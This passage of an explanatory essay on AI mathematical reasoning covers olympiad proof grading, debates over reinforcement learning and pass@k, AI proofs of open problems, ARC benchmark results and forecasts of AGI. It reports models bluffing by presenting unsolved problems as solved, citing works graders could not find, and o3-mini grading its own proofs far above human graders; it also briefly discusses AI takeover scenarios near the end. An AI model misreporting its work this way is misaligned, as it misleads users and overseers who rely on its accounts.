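- Some solutions rested on a false or unproven assumption, such as that a certain point lay outside a circle.
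- Others followed a hopeless strategy. Problem 3 describes a game between Alice and Bob, and most models set out to prove that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy.
- Mistakes in algebra or arithmetic were less of a problem, except for the original DeepSeek-R1.

Many of these habits make sense for a model whose training rewarded only final answers. Extending a pattern from small cases is a good way to find an answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer is correct. Alibaba's QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy Problem 5, but gave the single number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training that taught models to put one final answer in a box, where a program could find it.

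The models' answers also almost always presented the problem as solved. The only notable exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution. All four of Gemini's attempts at Problem 6 cited works that the graders couldn't find. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, so a weak contestant's answers are less misleading than a weak model's.

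Three models asked to grade the solutions couldn't reliably detect the bluffing, even with a marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points on average, while the human graders gave them 0.9. o4-mini was closer to the human graders overall, but it gave o1-pro 12.8 points where they gave 1.2.

The test had only six problems, so it could separate the top four models from the rest but couldn't reliably rank the models within either group. Those rankings don't affect its main result, which is that in March 2025 a high score for final answers was poor evidence that a public model could write a proof.

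### Gold medals and perfect scores

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, equivalent to five perfect proofs out of six and enough for a gold medal (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (The Standard, 2026) that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced perfect scores in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) adds that the companies received the problems only after the contestants sat the exam. RedNote said that it allowed no human help and the organisers graded its solutions. Its model was the lightest of three in its family, so a perfect score no longer required a company's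 largest model. In an informal test, the investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each.

### How models learned to write proofs

Training a model to write proofs is harder than training it to find answers, because a program can't compare a proof with an answer key. Something has to judge the whole argument. o3-mini gave high marks to bad proofs, so a developer who used it as the judge in early 2025 would have rewarded bluffing.

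One solution to bluffed proofs is to have the model write in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before. The other is to train a better judge of ordinary written proofs, which is easier to apply to new problems but can still make mistakes. For its 2025 entry, Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini that it had trained partly on theorem-proving data and that explored several solutions in parallel before settling on one.

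Parallel attempts help a great deal if the system can recognise a good one. Suppose a model writes a correct proof 10% of the time. Among 32 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%. But a system that picks an attempt at random is still right only 10% of the time, so the gain depends on how well the system can identify correct proofs.

A judge can also identify where a proof fails so that the model can revise it. Asking GPT-4 to review its own answers had often made them worse, but a judge that can use a formal checker is more reliable. According to Zhong (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, Huawei's entry was an agent built for the competition. It translated each problem into a formal representation, checked intermediate results and went back when one failed, and used tools to do symbolic calculations and draw geometric figures. Its perfect score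 is therefore evidence about a model with a scaffold, whereas RedNote presented its result as the score of a model.

### Does training add new answers?

A month after the first olympiad results, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) published a different criticism of reasoning models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They accept that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises scores, but argue that it makes models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce, without enabling them to solve new problems.

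The way the training works makes this plausible. In a common version called GRPO, an answer's advantage determines how much more or less likely the program makes it. The advantage compares the answer's reward *r* (1 or 0) with the rewards of its group, the answers sampled for the same problem:

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 92% of groups.

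To find out what a model can solve at all, Yue and colleagues used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. They estimated it by drawing *n* answers to each problem, counting the *c* correct ones and averaging

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

over all the problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong. With four samples of which one is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

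Given enough attempts, a base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, can solve more problems than the same model after training. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
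| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 9 | 52% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model scores nearly four times as high as the base model on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine attempts because it occasionally solves the second problem.

### What Yue and colleagues found

The team compared base and trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on mathematics with pictures followed the same pattern, although the base models in those tests had usually already had some fine-tuning.

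In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others as the training went on:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also listed which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

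Distillation, in which a model learns from the chains of thought of a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every *k*. So models of this size can learn to solve more problems, and the limit must come from the training method. Yue and colleagues suggest that a model can't easily discover new ways of reasoning by sampling from itself, because most outputs that depart from its existing patterns are nonsense and earn no reward.

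### Lucky answers and short training

The most obvious weakness of pass@k is that it counts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times, the number of samples the team drew, would have a 64% chance of being right at least once.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from valid reasoning by reading the chains of thought for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. They also removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the pattern stayed similar.

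But their standard for a valid chain seems generous, because an example they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors that someone grading it as a proof would have objected to. In it, the base model answers an AIME problem about how many of 900 residents own all four of certain things. The model's final equation is right, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it arrives at the correct answer, 73.

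Correct answers reached through bad reasoning therefore inflate pass@k, probably by more than the hand checks suggest. They can't explain the whole result, because the base models also caught up on programming, where a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow to show what reinforcement learning can do. Each step used 128 problems, so in 450 steps the model went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. By the end it did much better on those problems than on new ones, a sign of overfitting, which could have caused some of the decline in pass@256. Shorter training did little or no harm. The team also compared six training algorithms, taking the GRPO model from step 150. At pass@256, three of the six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on the new problems, and all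 six did on MATH-500. These differences are too small to show an improvement, but they also give no evidence that training narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training could take a model past its base. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly at large *k*, but the base model still did better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model past its base if it follows a curriculum. A curriculum, such as moving from easier problems to harder ones, could plausibly help because the model learns only from groups of answers with at least one success. Practice on easier problems may raise its chance of solving a hard one from almost nothing to a few percent, which would let it start learning from the hard problem too.

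The distinction between making an answer likelier and making a new one possible is also unclear for long proofs. If a proof has 100 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, it will write the whole proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 170 attempts. Training has only made a possible answer likelier, but in practice the model can now prove something it couldn't before. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of samples even random text would contain the answer, and they limit their claim to numbers of samples that are practical to draw. Their tests used competition problems, most of which a base model can solve within a few hundred attempts, so the results provide little evidence about problems that need much longer arguments.

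Whether the remaining narrowing matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks one question and reads one answer benefits from a higher pass@1. A mathematician who can check thousands of attempts with Lean needs only one to succeed, so losing coverage would make the model less useful to them.

### Proofs of open problems

Open problems provide a test that doesn't depend on pass@k, because no complete solution can be in the training data. Early successes were modest. Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better solutions, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36, as Quanta Magazine describes in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

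Progress in 2026 was much faster. In May, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem, and did so in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine. The same month, George Tsoukalas and colleagues described an agent in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean checks each step. The agent solved nine open problems of the kind Paul Erdős left behind (The Brief, *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, 2026). But in June, four leading models still fell short of top mathematicians on First Proof, a research-level test (Husain, *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, 2026).

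By September an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also reports rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, concerns the zeros of a function that determines how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all the zeros except some simple known ones lie on a single line. In August, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove this but had improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. An AI proof followed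 in October of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edges of the region where they could lie.

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge says he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude contributed a crucial step near the end.

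These proofs show that AI systems can produce rigorous arguments for hard problems, which *Proof or Bluff?* had called into question. They can't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because the systems also had stronger base models and, in some cases, formal checkers or a mathematician's guidance. They also don't show how often a model fails, since a single success can follow any number of failed attempts. But even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, these systems still solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

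### The medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, about a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration objecting to AI companies using major open problems as a benchmark. The signatories, who include Tao, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska, accept that language models can now solve such problems in many fields. Tao (2026) reproduces the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

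The medallists argue that a solution used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, which they value more than the solution itself. Someone who solved a famous problem had almost always found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified over years until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. An AI system can produce a solution without the understanding that used to accompany it, and companies often announce one before anyone has isolated its ideas or credited the earlier work behind it. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. They also worry about students, who develop their skills by working on problems that AI might now solve first.

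The medallists worry that human mathematicians could be left without understanding, even if a machine understood its proofs perfectly. They do not argue that the models fail to reason or produce wrong proofs, so their complaint differs from those of Apple's researchers and Petrov and colleagues.

The declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), though another Fields medallist, Tim Gowers, explained publicly why he had not signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards for understanding and proof have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one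 mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to work through AI proofs in the same way.

Human experts have already done this for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof of the full hypothesis will be a harder test of Nguyen's view. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no explanatory paper. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. In late November, it still lacked a complete explanation for human readers, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

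## Forecasts of AI progress based on reasoning failures

Forecasters also use tests of reasoning. If models fail these tests because of how language models work, larger versions will keep failing, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, may be further off than it looks. But if developers can fix the weaknesses that cause the failures, current results are a poor guide to how next year's models will perform.

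*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a June 2024 post by an author who writes as eggsyntax, argues that forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on whether language models can reason generally. The post responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that larger models could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. François Chollet, who created a set of visual puzzles called ARC, thought that language models of any size would be unable to do such work because they only match new problems against the vast number they have already seen.

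### A forecast in percentages

Eggsyntax defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully, step by step, in unfamiliar situations. This ability is a matter of degree, and people have limits too. For example, few could play seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe in their heads, though its rules are simple.

The post cited as evidence the models' poor performance at stacking blocks (especially renamed ones), scheduling trips and meetings, and ARC. If the models can't reason generally, and neither larger models nor added tools can make up for it, dangerous AGI is at least one major breakthrough away. Eggsyntax remarks that an AI would struggle to stage a coup if it couldn't schedule a meeting with its co-conspirators.

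The argument depends on all of those conditions, and eggsyntax was unsure about each. The researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had suggested that models were merely unreliable, with small errors adding up over many steps. If so, larger models should do better because they would make fewer mistakes.

Eggsyntax gave probabilities for five predictions and revised them four months later in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). The 85% mark in the table is the score needed to win the ARC competition's grand prize. The scores in the last column are from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

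| Prediction | June 2024 | November 2024 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models get better at blocks and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% | They got better |
| A language model alone reaches 85% on ARC before a hybrid system does | 10% | 20% | Probably happened |
| GPT-5 or Claude 4, with Python and a loop, can reach 85% | 60% | 75% | GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% |
| GPT-6 or Claude 5, with the same help, can reach 85% | 75% | 90% | GPT-6 scored 98.5% |
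| The current architecture, with tools, can do original AI research | 65% | 80% | No agreed test |

The main reason for the revision was o1-preview's success with blocks. On ARC, o1-preview scored 21.2%, up from 9% for GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, did about as well. Separately, the scheduling evidence had weakened because a reader had found many errors in the paper behind it.

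The first prediction came true, but not quite as eggsyntax had described. Much of the improvement came from training models to reason and letting them write more before answering, so the higher scores don't show how much increasing model size alone would have helped.

The second prediction's outcome is the most surprising, because eggsyntax had expected a scaffold to win. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs per puzzle and scored 43%. The best later scaffolded entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored 53.6% on the original puzzles, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed 85%. However, the leaderboard lists only submitted systems, and it's debatable whether Deep Think counts as a model on its own.

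In a review 18 months after the first post, eggsyntax wrote that the question still mattered for timelines but that the evidence for general reasoning had grown significantly stronger. Eggsyntax also wrote that essentially all the sceptical evidence had stopped holding for the best models within four months. This is an overstatement, since o1-preview still failed nearly half of the renamed blocks problems and almost four-fifths of the ARC puzzles.

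In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax considers the question of general reasoning answered and sees no fundamental limit in the architecture. The author gives an 80% chance that language models will reach AGI if progress continues as expected. Part of the evidence is an experiment in which models investigated invented scientific domains and could work out the rules up to some level of complexity, but not reliably.

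### ARC after 2024

Each of the original ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind of puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people new to the game.

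| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch was 0.51%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to still need more actions than people, even in games the AI solved. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

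Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) is only partly right to credit the harness. The second harness helped a great deal, but it gave the model no information about the games, and 62.7% was already far above the scores from March. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings had only tripled GPT-5.6's score.

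A more elaborate scaffold raised existing models' scores more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99%, and GPT-5.6 scored 95%. These results are for the public games, and the team reran games with low scores and kept the better result. Still, GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% in July was a poor forecast of what AI systems could do with such games, even within that month.

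Small systems have also improved. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87% on the public leaderboard with an open model, four modest graphics processors and no internet access. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, which supports eggsyntax's guess that scaffolding would help a lot.

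However, a high ARC score doesn't establish general intelligence. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. If a model that small can solve a third of the puzzles, solving that many can't require broad ability. ARC Prize also declines to call Astra AGI because the games in its test have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. The organization plans a fourth test for early 2027 that will require new ideas.

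Chollet said in 2024 that he doubted a language model would reach 80% within a year, and that if one did, people should look at how it was done. Eggsyntax objected that Chollet was treating low scores as evidence against the models while reserving the right to dismiss high ones. The method matters, as the 76-million-parameter model shows, but a forecaster who intends to discount some methods should say which ones before seeing the results.

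### Sotala's surprising failures

In April 2025, Kaj Sotala made a more ambitious argument in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, which describes simple tasks that models failed although they could do much harder ones. One was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had double-checked its answer, but pieces vanished and reappeared partway through the answer. GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution and called it minimal, although 15 moves are enough.

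Other failures appeared in fiction writing. A character left her jacket in a closet with an item in its pocket, but later touched the item in her pocket. Claude also suggested that two federal agents pose as health inspectors to enter a hospital, although they could have entered on their own authority. Sotala thinks models apply a stock pattern, such as the undercover agent, without checking whether it fits.

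His argument runs as follows:

1. Given everything else the models can do, they should succeed at these tasks.
2. They fail, so what they learned in training must not generalise well.
3. AGI has to cope with new situations, so it will need some further breakthrough.
4. Developers can easily train models on any published example, so later success on these tasks would be no evidence against the argument.

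The view can still be refuted, because the last step rules out only successes on tasks that developers have trained on. Suppose that a model without general ability fails a new, simple task 60% of the time, and a model with it fails 20% of the time. A failure then triples the odds that the ability is missing, and a success halves them (40% against 80%). Once developers have trained on the task, both kinds of model will probably pass, so a success means very little. Sotala is therefore right to discount later successes on his published examples. But if failures on new tasks count as evidence against general ability, successes on new tasks must count as evidence for it.

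GPT-4.5 had disappointed him, but he wrote that he would take more seriously the idea that scaling could lead to AGI if larger models began to generalise better at the old rate again. At first he was 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the outlook. After discussing it with readers, he lowered this to 30% at most, because he could see how a model might learn general habits such as checking whether anything it had written contradicted an earlier detail.

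Readers also pointed out that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini solved the sliding puzzle, o3 by writing a search program. One reader proved that 15 moves is the minimum, since the distances between the pieces' starting squares and their targets add up to 15. Another tried the puzzle using only text, as a model must, and repeatedly lost track of the pieces before finding a solution. Seth Herd, who writes about AI systems with added memory, replied that people rarely generalise without careful thought either. Psychologists find that people who have learned to solve a puzzle often fail to apply the method when the names and appearance change. Herd thinks that models mainly lack the ability to remember and build on what they work out, and that developers can add this without a breakthrough.

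Eggsyntax pointed to the many failed predictions that language models would never do certain things. Sotala answered that his claim was different, because he expected models to learn any particular task but to keep showing puzzling gaps elsewhere.

Sotala also predicted that models would keep getting better scores in mathematics, programming and logic, but would produce few novel results and generalise poorly beyond those fields. The AI proofs of famous conjectures count against the prediction of few novel results. Results on ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against the prediction of poor generalisation because, as ARC Prize (2026) points out, a model can't have memorised its hidden games. But a computer can check success in both areas, so these results are weak evidence about tasks such as keeping a story consistent.

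Sotala also never defines "breakthrough". If training models to reason counts as one, he could be right that AGI required breakthroughs but wrong that it was therefore far away.

### What a claim of lasting limits needs

Lawrence Chan, who reran part of Apple's Tower of Hanoi test, proposed standards for claims that language models have fundamental limits. He wants them to rest on broad empirical trends or on theorems that apply to real models, since results from a few toy problems have often failed to generalize. A critic should also explain why the limit hasn't stopped models from writing code or conversing fluently, and why it will matter later. Finally, the critic should give a reason to expect the limit to survive researchers' efforts to remove it, since many earlier limits did not. In 2020, for example, GPT-3 could barely add two-digit numbers.

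The arguments covered so far only partly meet these standards. The theorems about transformers are strongest for a model that answers in a single forward pass, which reasoning models don't have to do. Sotala explains why high benchmark scores might mislead, but his evidence is anecdotal, and he admits he has no strong theoretical reason to expect scaling to stay stalled.

Chan also rejects the idea that a system either reasons or memorises. Someone learning a new task may begin by memorising examples, then pick up shallow rules of thumb and later find deeper, more general ones. People catch balls, for example, by using rules of thumb rather than solving differential equations. On this view, researchers learn little from showing that a model relies on rules of thumb, and should ask how well those rules generalise to the tasks that matter.

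Chan would be persuaded, for example, if developers became unable to train models with more computing power, if models stayed easy to distract with irrelevant details, or if the trend towards greater reliability stopped far below human level. These are good tests because they concern trends rather than single failures. But it could be unfair to apply his standards only to sceptics, because someone who predicts steady progress towards AGI also needs a reason to think that past trends will continue.

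### What sceptics can still point to

Gary Marcus continues to argue that the problem with language models' reasoning is fundamental. His *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed* (2026) discusses the survey by Song, Han and Goodman and concludes that close to a trillion dollars of investment hasn't fixed reasoning. He urges companies to look for alternatives to language models. The survey shows failures in many areas, but it can't show whether models are becoming more reliable, because a collection of failures leaves out the tasks that models get right and can include failures that newer models no longer make.

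Sceptics have a stronger case when they say that developers fix known examples without fixing the underlying weakness. Fine-tuning on the problem about Alice's brother taught Llama to solve that problem but not a close variant. Hidden tests partly address this objection. The December winner's score on ARC-AGI-2 came from an offline run on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), so nobody could have trained on the answers. But developers can still train on similar puzzles, and a hidden test in a familiar format doesn't show how a system would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

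Models' abilities also remain uneven. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasted that model's impressive mathematics with its 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had identified one reason for such low scores. In 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the models often understood the immediate effect of an action but formed a false theory of the game as a whole.

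In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Astra is probably a genuine advance. He notes that the model wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games, such as "retract10 to2" for moving one mechanism, and he feels vindicated because he has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He has a point about the usefulness of symbols, but Astra devised this notation itself, which weakens the case for giving up on language models.

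Marcus still expects many problems with open-ended tasks. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, bet about ten tasks, and as far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no AI had succeeded at any of them. A bet like this is more informative than an argument over the latest failure because it fixes the tasks in advance, so neither side can change the standard afterwards.

### Consequences for safety planning

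If language models have a lasting limit, society has more time to prepare for AGI, but it's hard to say how much more because nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. Some current safety research might also become less useful, because a system with a different design might not write a chain of thought that people could monitor, and methods for studying transformers might not work on it. It therefore makes sense for some researchers to prepare for other designs. But Herd worries that too many will assume language models can't reach AGI and will neglect the systems most likely to reach it.

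If the limits are temporary, a model's inability to do something dangerous is a safeguard that may soon disappear. On ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A developer relying on its models' inability to navigate unfamiliar environments would have had about four months to replace that safeguard. Developers should therefore test each new model with the best scaffold available and have controls ready before they are needed. Eggsyntax adds that progress is likely to become very fast once AI can do the work of AI researchers, which would leave even less time.

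A model whose abilities stay high but uneven could be dangerous without being generally intelligent. One of Sotala's readers argued that an AI might make basic mistakes in unfamiliar areas and still be superhumanly persuasive or strategic, especially if it could find its own weaknesses and build training data to correct them. Sotala doubted that one such skill would be enough to take over the world. An AI that killed everyone with a biological weapon, for example, would have nobody left to maintain the infrastructure it runs on. But he accepted that an AI might destroy both itself and humanity in a failed attempt, so the disagreement matters little for preventing a catastrophe.

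The record up to December 2026 fits a mixture of temporary limits and uneven ability better than a fixed barrier. Evaluators should therefore test directly for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make weapons, because a model that scores poorly on puzzles may still have them. Conversely, a model that proves theorems may still be too unreliable to supervise other AI systems, so anyone who wants to use it for supervision needs to test it on that task.
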